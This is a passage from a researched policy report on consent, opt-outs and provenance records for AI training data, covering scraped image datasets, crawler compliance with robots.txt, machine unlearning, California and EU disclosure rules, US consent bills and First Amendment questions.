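| Text inside the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Hidden file data | 108,951 | 2.27% |
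| Any of the three | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The three counts add up to only 747 more than the total, so hardly any images carried a notice in more than one place. A developer who checked only the captions would have missed more than 90% of the images with notices. The share was almost identical in the larger subset, and the researchers estimate that about 122 million English-language pairs in the full pool carry a notice.

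A copyright notice is weak evidence of refusal, since many photographers and cameras add one automatically and it doesn't mention AI. Watermarks are similarly weak evidence, but more common. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between 9% and 13%, which would be 1.2 to 1.7 billion images in the full pool.

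Software can't yet find those watermarks reliably. One detector found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test but only 52% in the CommonPool sample. More than half of the images it flagged in that sample had no watermark, often because it mistook ordinary text for one. LAION published scores with LAION-5B to help users avoid watermarked images, but in a sample of 1,308 images, the scores missed about half the watermarks, and about two-thirds of the images they flagged had none.

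The researchers then examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45% of the smaller subset. Two people read and classified each domain's terms of service. About 57% of the images came from domains that prohibit scraping in general, and another 3% from domains that prohibit both scraping and AI use. One-third of the images came from domains that limit content to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

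The researchers acknowledge a weakness in those percentages. CommonPool records the address of each image file but not the address of the page where it appeared. Many websites store their pictures with companies such as Amazon, whose terms do not show what the website's owner wanted. Such storage and delivery companies supplied almost half the images from the top 50 domains. The DataComp team discarded the page addresses when it built the pool, so nobody can now check the terms that applied to those images.

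The researchers requested robots.txt files from 96,436 addresses at the top 50 domains and received 81,273. Nearly all the sites that named AI crawlers did so to keep them out.

| Crawler | Images from sites that name it | Share from sites that block it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 87.0% |
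| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | Almost 100% |
| Google's image search crawler | 224,268 | 0% |
| Any crawler not named | 475,139 | 3.9% |

The last row shows how the refusals fail. Anyone who wants CommonPool's images downloads them from the listed addresses, using a tool that by default doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler. Sites that block GPTBot by name rarely block unnamed visitors, so the tool can usually still download their images. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it archives pages, but many sites have since blocked it, and CommonPool still lists their addresses.

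The robots.txt figures show that a published list of links can't reflect a website owner's later change of mind. They aren't evidence that the DataComp team disobeyed those files when it built the pool. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, a few months after the team published its dataset, so every refusal that names GPTBot came later.

The researchers recommend that dataset compilers publish the page address with each image and warn users that they are responsible for their own downloads. They would also prefer a single, recognised way to refuse, and a rule that developers must get permission first. They consider registries such as Spawning's inadequate because many owners don't know anyone is scraping their work.

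None of the counted refusals came from the people in the pictures. A portrait without a watermark, on a site that allows crawlers, would count as unrestricted even if the person in it had spent years trying to get it taken down.

### Whether crawlers obey

Websites have moved quickly to restrict crawlers since CommonPool appeared. Shayne Longpre and colleagues' *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that robots.txt files fully restricted more than 28% of the text from the most important, actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training set. Most of these restrictions had appeared within a year.

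Many crawlers respect websites' opt-outs, but not reliably. Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits from publishers' alarm, but the university researchers had no such interest and found a similar problem.

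In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, set up new domains that banned all bots and then asked the AI search service Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages, while ChatGPT's crawler stopped when it read the ban. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity sent another one disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this.

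Much of this traffic serves AI search rather than training, so the figures can't show how many training sets contain pages whose owners refused. They do show that a site has to block bots technically to keep them out, which a person who appears in one of its photos can't do.

### Removing someone after training

An objection is most useful before training. After training, the developer can still leave the person out of its next dataset, as Meta promises to do for users who object. HmbBfDI warned that training cannot be reversed and that an objection has no effect on a model that has already learned from the data. CNIL therefore advises developers who hold particularly sensitive data to notify people and then wait before training.

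The only certain way to remove someone's influence from a model is to retrain it without their data. Retraining a large model after each objection is far too expensive, but a developer could collect objections and apply them all when it trains the next version.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to do it more cheaply. One method, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, requires preparation:

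1. The developer divides the training data into separate groups.
2. It trains a small model on each group and combines their answers.
3. When someone withdraws, it retrains only the model whose group contained their data, starting from a saved copy made before it reached that data.

This method removes the data. It made removal 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on one set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times as fast on ImageNet. It suits developers of large models badly because they want one model that learns from all the data.

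Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information. They are cheaper, but the information may still be in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested language models adjusted this way and found that they retained about 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models to use less memory, a routine step, the figure rose to 83%. A person whose data a company had "unlearned" this way could not tell whether it might come back.

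For most people, having their data removed from a finished model would make little difference. One holiday photo among billions has almost no effect on the model, and image generators mostly memorise pictures that appear many times in their training data. Removal matters much more to someone whose face or address the model can reproduce.

Regulators can go further and order a company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 in a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had used customers' photos to build face recognition software for sale to other businesses. It had turned on face recognition by default for most users, though it asked first in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU. Everalbum had to delete the face data of users who had not expressly consented and the models it had built from users' photos.

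The European Data Protection Board's opinion allows regulators to order the deletion of an unlawful dataset or even of the model trained on it. The campaign group noyb argues that if a court found Meta's training unlawful, Meta would have to delete its whole model, because nobody could separate the European data from the rest. It also calculates that damages of €500 for each of Meta's 400 million European users would total about €200 billion. These are threats, and no court has ordered anything of the kind against Meta. But if regulators are willing to order deletion, developers have a strong reason to make sure they have a valid legal basis before training, and individual objections don't give them that reason.

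### How many people object

Meta doesn't appear to have published how many Europeans objected, and there are few measured opt-out rates for AI training. Spawning's figure of 80 million counts images, so it doesn't show how many people opted out.

As a rough comparison, patients in England can refuse to let the health service use their records for research and planning, and about 5% have done so. More than a million of them opted out in June 2021, after newspapers reported on a plan to collect more data from family doctors. The plan affected everyone whether or not they read about it, so the earlier low rate probably reflected ignorance as much as agreement.

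A low opt-out rate can't show that people consent. Iceland's data protection authority told residents that if they did nothing, "Meta will assume that you have agreed" (Ísland.is, *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence*, 2025). Meta doesn't legally need to assume this, because legitimate interest doesn't require agreement. Its list of objections proves who refused but contains no information about what anyone else wants.

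In 2025, noyb commissioned the research company GfK to poll 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb was campaigning against Meta's AI training at the time, and people often tell pollsters they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests. Still, the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be a majority.

The best argument for opt-outs is that nothing else works for billions of items. That is true for a scraper like LAION, which cannot reach the people in its pictures. It is much less convincing for Meta, which notified its users about the training, gave them a link to a form, and could have put a "yes" button in the same message. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told The Brussels Times (*Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*) that consent from 10% of Meta's 400 million European users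 would be "clearly sufficient" to learn European languages and idioms. If the 7% in the German poll were typical of Europe and all of them agreed, Meta would have 28 million people. That is fewer than Schrems's 40 million, but about 14,000 times as many as Sony recruited for its image dataset.

Schrems was talking about language, and Meta may need more data for other purposes. Volunteers might also differ from other users, as Sony's participants did. Either problem could make the model worse, but neither shows that asking for consent was impossible.

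Opt-outs also take people more work as the number of developers grows, because each developer can have its own form. Someone without a Meta account has to supply documents to a company they never dealt with. To apply an objection to photos on other people's accounts, a developer would also have to keep a face scan of the person who objected. Meta could avoid some of this by asking users, when they upload a picture, whether the other people in it agree to its use for training, and leaving the picture out if the user says no or doesn't know.

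## Records of where training data came from

A person can't object to the use of a photo without knowing that a developer has it. A provenance record can supply part of that information by documenting where a dataset came from, under what licence and how people have changed it since. Unlike a consent record, which covers one person's agreement, it usually covers a whole dataset or one of its sources, so a developer can complete it without contacting anyone in the data.

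### One dataset's record

In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, which became a standard test of whether software could tell that two photos showed the same person. A short provenance record for it would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing face recognition on ordinary photos |
| Contents | 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, with their names |
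| Source | News photos and captions from Yahoo News, by way of an earlier dataset |
| Processing | Software found the faces; the researchers removed duplicates and corrected names |
| Licence | None; copyright stays with the news publishers |
| Notice to the people shown | None |
| Consent from the people shown | None |

Consent records for the same photos would need 5,749 entries, one for each person. The researchers didn't ask these people for consent, although finding them would have been easier than with most scraped data, because the captions gave their names and many were politicians, athletes or actors.

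*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) uses this dataset as a worked example, largely because its creators had provided "exemplary documentation". The last two rows therefore aren't the result of careless record-keeping, but of the creators collecting photos that nobody pictured had agreed to supply.

### Datasheets

A datasheet is a questionnaire that a dataset's creators fill in by hand and publish with the data. Gebru and colleagues took the name from electronics, where each component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover each stage of a dataset, from the reasons for making it to the plans for maintaining it.

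If a dataset relates to people, its creators should say whether they notified the people and whether they got the data from them or from somewhere else, such as a website. They should also say whether those people agreed to let anyone collect and use their data. If the people did agree, the creators should describe how they asked for consent and reproduce the "exact language to which the individuals consented". If people can revoke their consent, the creators should explain how.

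Full answers to a datasheet's questions would cover much of what a consent record says about purpose, method and withdrawal, but for the dataset as a whole, not for each person. Answering is voluntary, and Gebru and colleagues write that they don't intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Dataset creators can also interpret the consent question broadly. LAION answered a similar question for LAION-5B by counting websites' robots.txt files as consent from the sites' users, while Sony's datasheet for FHIBE describes a form that participants signed. The question is still worth asking because the answers let readers see such differences.

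### Audits of licences

Documentation often goes missing when developers copy and combine datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. The researchers chose these collections for their popularity. Annotators, guided by legal and AI experts, recorded each dataset's name, contents, sources, creators and licence, with some help from software.

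The researchers then compared their findings with the information on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. The researchers found many of the missing licences by tracing datasets back to their creators, which reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%.

The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered almost 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions, which the dataset licences often omitted.

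These audits cover copyright licences and website terms, which companies have the money and lawyers to defend. A condition set by someone who appears in a photo, such as "research only", would probably be lost at least as often.

### A corporate standard with a consent field

In November 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, published draft data provenance standards written by experts from nineteen large companies (Data & Trust Alliance's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023)). According to CMSWire, the eight standards covered matters such as a dataset's source, its lineage and the legal rights attached to it. They are meant to ensure that a company receiving data gets this information in the same form from every supplier.

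The version the alliance released in 2024 includes a field for the location of consent documents, which is the most direct link between records of data's origin and records of consent in any of these schemes. A photo agency could enter the address of its archive of written releases, and a developer's lawyers could then ask to see a sample.

However, the field contains only an address. A supplier can fill it in correctly even if the releases at that address are from 2005 and don't mention AI. The standard is also voluntary, and a company that scrapes its own data has no supplier to demand the field from.

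### California's twelve questions

California made some documentation compulsory with AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that the developer must address on its website, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
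- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether any of the data is under copyright;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

Under the seventh topic, the most relevant to the people in the data, the developer must say whether the datasets include personal information. The developer does not have to say how much there is, whom it concerns or whether those people consented.

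Even a "no" would not show that a dataset is free of information about people, because AB 2013 borrows its definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law. That law excludes most information that is lawfully available to the public. It also excludes information that someone shared with another person without restricting the audience. A developer that scraped family photos from public blogs could argue that they contained no personal information.

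OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's generative systems in a few paragraphs and names no datasets. It says OpenAI tries to reduce personal information but that "some of our data may include personal information". Users can opt out of having their content used for training and can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is different from removing it from the training data.

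Other companies' disclosures are similarly broad. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both Anthropic's and OpenAI's first filings as broad and generalised. The California law calls for only a "high-level summary", so these companies may be complying with it.

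AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition, and its Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to models released since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

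The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
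| The developer's own users | Which services supplied the data |

The Commission hopes that the summaries will help people use their data protection rights, but the form has no question about consent. It mentions personal data only as an example of what a developer might include when describing smaller public datasets or unnamed private ones. It also does not require a list of individual items. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about domains not listed in the summary, and the person asking must already know which website to ask about.

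OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company trained the model on more than a billion images, including images of people, and more than a million hours of video. It doesn't name the image datasets. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, which it lists as a source of text. Where the form requires a list of domains, OpenAI gives only types of site, such as technical repositories, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites".

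Some of OpenAI's answers are hard to interpret. The summary says that its crawler, GPTBot, collected data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. In California, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to when others archived the pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. OpenAI also ticks a box it added, marked "Other", instead of "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has licensed data from rights holders.

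According to the user data section of its summary, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT interactions, including images, depending on each user's settings. Someone who uploads a group photo can opt out, but the summary describes no equivalent choice for the other people in the picture. OpenAI explains in detail how it respects websites' refusals but doesn't mention consent from the people shown in images.

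### Grades for the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. By early December 2026 it had found 80 and graded 64, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Another 46 models appeared to need a summary, but the researchers couldn't find one. Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries earned a B or better for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ on that measure, including the one for GPT-6 Astra.

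AIAL complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of a model's documentation. At the time, no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which edition, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. The AI Office is now investigating compliance.

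The best grades went mainly to small companies and open research projects, which suggests that developers can give useful answers on the form when they want to. Among image generators, Bria AI earned an A+ for usefulness, Adobe's Firefly a B+ and Midjourney a D+. Bria and Adobe train largely on licensed pictures, so they have less reason to be vague. But rights holders grant those licences, and AIAL doesn't grade developers on whether the people in the pictures consented.

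A person can also ask a developer directly for their data. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. According to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the responses addressed the request for training data. The center asked California's privacy agency to confirm that state law already gives people the right to an answer. An answer would help someone in a photo more than another general summary would, but the developer would still need a way to find the photo.

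### Bills for copyright owners

Three bills would require developers to answer questions about particular works, but for the benefit of copyright owners.

In California, AB 412 would make developers document the copyrighted works they know they used, and give rights holders a way to ask whether their registered works were among them (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), April 2025 version). The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then held it over in the Senate for 2026. OpenAI opposed such disclosure at a legislative hearing in December 2025, where its representative pointed to its agreements with news organisations (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)). The two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, and any bill that had not passed by then would have to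 start again.

The federal TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work get a subpoena from a court clerk. The subpoena would require the developer to hand over records identifying the works it used. If the developer refused, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

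The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. The office would keep a public database of the notices. Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

If the Evanston mother whose Flickr pictures ended up in MegaFace took them herself, she probably owns the copyright and could request a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, but her children couldn't, because they only appear in the pictures. Someone who takes a selfie is both the rights holder and the person depicted, so they could use the TRAIN Act too, but AB 412 would also expect them to have registered the selfie.

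| Measure | Who can use it | What a person in someone else's photo could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Anyone | That the data may include personal information |
| EU template | Anyone | Broad types of source, and the main websites if the developer lists them |
| AB 412 | Owners of registered works | Nothing, unless the photographer asks |
| TRAIN Act | Copyright owners | Nothing, unless the photographer asks |
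| CLEAR Act | Anyone who searches the notices | Perhaps that a photo they already know about is listed |

A photographer who receives an answer from a developer might not pass it on to the person in the picture. A stock photographer might want payment from the developer, while the person pictured might want the developer to stop using the image. Some bills would go beyond disclosure and require consent before training.

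### xAI's lawsuit and trade secrets

xAI sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that datasets are valuable because they aren't public. It also claimed that California was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague to follow.

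On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On xAI's free speech claim, Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "strains credulity" that no customer could use the information, but also that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had presented evidence.

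The vagueness claim also didn't persuade Bernal. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision and the law was still in force. In its brief supporting California, summarised on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, the Knight Institute argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that spread accurate information about products.

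xAI's argument has some force for data that a developer has carefully selected. Anyone can visit a public website, but a list of which thousand sites produced the best model would save a competitor a great deal of work. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. That is a reason to limit detail, which the European template does by requiring almost nothing about licensed data. It isn't a reason to disclose nothing, and Open Future (2024) argues that trade secrets should not serve as a blanket excuse. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for other people's personal data.

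The trade-secret argument is weakest for information about consent. If a developer published the share of recognisable people in its images who had signed a release, competitors would learn very little about which images it used. Telling someone whether their photo was in the data would reveal almost as little, but the developer would need to check who was asking, because a rival could send thousands of such requests. The state's defence of AB 2013 would also apply reasonably well to disclosures about consent, because some customers would rather not use a model trained on data about people who never agreed. But Bernal noted that customers' curiosity alone generally can't justify compelled disclosure.

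### From provenance to consent

The best argument for provenance records is that people have already used them to find out what happened to their photos. Reporters could connect the Evanston children to MegaFace because the dataset kept links to Flickr. Human Rights Watch found the Brazilian children because LAION published a link and caption for each picture. DataComp discarded the page addresses, which also removed the best starting point for asking the people in its images for consent.

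Recording where training data came from takes little work if a developer does it from the start. The scraper already has each page's address and the date, and a single datasheet can cover a billion pictures. Reconstructing this information later is much harder, as Longpre's team found when it had to trace licences by hand.

Detailed records can threaten privacy. The links that helped Human Rights Watch could also lead a stranger to a child's photo and, through the caption, to the child's name. The summaries that AB 2013 and the AI Act require avoid this risk mainly because they contain so little detail. A developer could keep the item-level record private and answer individual requests, with a regulator checking the answers.

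Good provenance records can also make a dataset look more respectable than it is. A complete and accurate record for the Girls Do Porn videos, for instance, would have pointed to contracts that the studio obtained by deception.

Developers could fill part of this gap without identifying anyone. For each source, they could state whether the people shown had agreed to AI training, quote the consent wording, and say who holds the forms. For scraped photos, they would state that nobody was asked. Neither AB 2013 nor the European template requires this. A regulator would also need the power to inspect a sample of the forms to check these statements. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in its summary correctly, but does not check whether particular items were in the training data.

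## Bills requiring consent before training, and their constitutional limits

Disclosure laws don't stop developers from training on a photo of someone without that person's consent. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would let the person sue.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, would make anyone who uses a person's data without "express, prior consent" liable to that person. Such use includes training a generative AI system that the provider sells, licenses or otherwise uses, and generating content that imitates the person.

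The bill's definition of data covers any information that describes a specific person or that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly, such as a face, a location or a browsing history. A doctor's anecdote about an unnamed patient would count if a reader could work out who the patient was. The bill also covers any copyrighted work that an individual made. National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concludes that the bill would make fair use, AI companies' main defence in copyright cases, meaningless.

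The bill lists AI training as only one example of use, and it has no exceptions for news, research or public information. Read literally, it would let an indicted mayor sue a newspaper for printing the mayor's name. Courts would surely refuse to apply it that way, so the sponsors would need to add exceptions, which can create constitutional problems of their own.

Consent counts only if the person takes a clear step beforehand to agree to the specific use. It is invalid if the company:

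- obtained it by coercion or deception;
- made it a condition of using a product and then did more with the data than the product reasonably needs;
- shared the data with a third party that it hadn't named to the person, separately from its terms of service.

The rule on third parties would disqualify many existing releases. Models who signed Getty Images' 2022 release, for instance, agreed to AI training without knowing which companies would do it.

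The bill makes consent a defence that the developer has to prove, so a developer with no record would usually lose. But it does not require developers to keep records, and it sets no rules for what a record should contain, who signs for a child, or what happens when someone withdraws consent.

A person who sues and wins could recover their actual losses, three times the developer's profits from the data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to keep people out of court or class actions.

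If all 672,057 people in MegaFace sued and won the minimum, they would receive about $672 million. Getting their consent at Sony's price per person would have cost about $257 million, plus the cost of finding them. Excluding that search cost, asking first would be cheaper if more than about 38% of them sued and won. Far fewer would probably sue, because the bill doesn't require developers to disclose whose data they used.

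The sponsors' best argument is that consumers need legal tools of their own. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal argued that consumers shouldn't rely on "government enforcement alone". Experience with existing laws supports this. The FBI carried out 29 inspections under Section 2257 and then stopped, while private lawsuits under the Illinois biometric law cost Facebook $650 million.

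As of June 2026, Congress Docket's tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Other consent bills

An earlier proposal, the AI CONSENT Act of 2024, would have required online platforms to get people's informed consent before training on their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced it, according to *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent*, from Senator Ben Ray Luján's office. Axios' *Senators unveil AI data consent bill* (2024) reports that the commission would have had to consider "consumer fatigue". The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

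Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has proposed a right to sue much like Hawley and Blumenthal's, but it is unclear whether her plan still includes it. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included a right to sue over training on personal data without explicit consent. The office's summary of the draft bill, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists protections for copyrighted works and against digital replicas, but not that right. A few weeks later, Blackburn wrote in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* that the bill would create the right.

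Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot companies from training on minors' personal data, even with consent, except to test for safety risks. EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026) states that children "should not have to surrender their intimate conversations" to improve a commercial product. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied that companies would have to collect more data to find out which users are minors (Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*). EFF wants limits on training with chat logs to apply to everyone, which would remove the need to check ages.

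Several other bills concern people a company already deals with. A New Jersey bill would restrict training on chatbot users' conversations. It was in committee in November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Washington State legislators want to stop employers from selling workers' emails and messages as training data. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the collapsed airline Spirit sold employee records and millions of emails to Google for $10 million. Spirit had every employee's name and could have asked for their consent. Instead, Google and the flight attendants' union agreed on terms meant to make the data anonymous, and a judge approved the sale in November 2026.

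In Britain, Chi Onwurah, a member of Parliament, proposed banning anyone from making a "digital twin" of a person without their explicit consent (Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*). The ban would cover simulations of how a person looks, thinks or behaves, including the profiles that platforms build to predict what users will do. Children under 13 could not consent, and educational research could be exempt. Onwurah introduced the proposal through a parliamentary procedure that seldom leads to a law.

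### Screening for abuse images and banning replicas

The day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a much narrower one. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would give the federal standards agency NIST a year to publish voluntary guidance on finding, removing and reporting child sexual abuse images in scraped datasets. Developers who followed the guidance would be protected from lawsuits over that work unless they were grossly negligent, reckless or worse.

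The protection matters because developers may avoid looking for these images for fear of finding that they possess them. But the bill doesn't require screening, and a company that ignores the guidance faces no new penalty. In *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator John Cornyn's office, the sponsors cite the Stanford study that found more than 3,000 entries in LAION-5B that were likely abuse material. They also cite nearly half a million reports of AI-related abuse material in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 70,000 in all of 2024.

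Those reports don't measure how much new material AI is producing. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had made the vast majority of the year's AI-related reports after scanning its training data. Amazon's scanning is better evidence for the bill than the sponsors gave, because it shows that a large company can screen at this scale without identifying anyone. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, PROACTIV had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026.

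Laws on digital replicas regulate what a model produces. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others (Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026)). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill in June (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). In late November, lawmakers were still debating its effect on free speech, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026). Tennessee has had a law against unauthorised voice replicas since 2024 (The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

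These laws are easier to use than a consent rule because an actor can hear an imitation of their voice but can't see what is in a training set. They do much less for someone whose photo was used to train a face recognition system, which never produces a picture of anyone.

### Whether training is speech

Suppose Congress passed a statute stricter and simpler than any of these, which barred a developer from training on an item unless it held a consent record for every identifiable person in it. Developers would challenge the statute under the First Amendment, relying mainly on Sorrell v. IMS Health, a 2011 Supreme Court case about prescription records.

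Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used the records to plan sales visits. Vermont prohibited the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor consented, though researchers and insurers could still use them. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and that Vermont had singled out marketing and the companies that did it. The dissenters thought the law was ordinary regulation of business.

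Scholars disagree about how far that reasoning extends. Jane Bambauer (2014), in *Is Data Speech?*, argues that the First Amendment should protect data collection because people need it to learn, so a state should have to justify restricting it. Neil Richards (2015), in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional*, reads *Sorrell* as a ruling against a law that discriminated between speakers. He warns that if all data were speech, courts could strike down most regulation of a digital economy.

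Lower courts have given collectors some support. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the First Amendment protects recording the police in public, because a right to publish a recording would mean little without a right to make it. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington accepted that the amendment plausibly protects scraping by researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination.

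When a company trains a model privately, software adjusts the numbers in the model, and nobody reads or hears anything until someone uses the model. LAION's publication of a dataset is much closer to the speech in *Sorrell*. But restrictions on the materials used to produce speech can also violate the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

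That comparison works only if what a model produces is speech, which courts have not settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's replies were speech. Richards's reading seems better for a face recognition company that only sells matches. For a model that answers questions about public events, a court would probably agree with Bambauer that the statute restricts what people can learn.

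### Which test would apply

If the statute restricts speech, the constitutional test depends on whether the restriction is based on content. The Third Circuit held after *Reed* that Section 2257 is content-based. A developer would argue that the consent statute is too, since it requires a record for a photo of a mountaineer but not for one of a mountain. The government could cite a 2022 case about billboards in Austin, Texas, in which the Supreme Court held that a rule isn't content-based merely because officials must read a sign to apply it. It could add that the statute treats flattering and hostile portraits alike.

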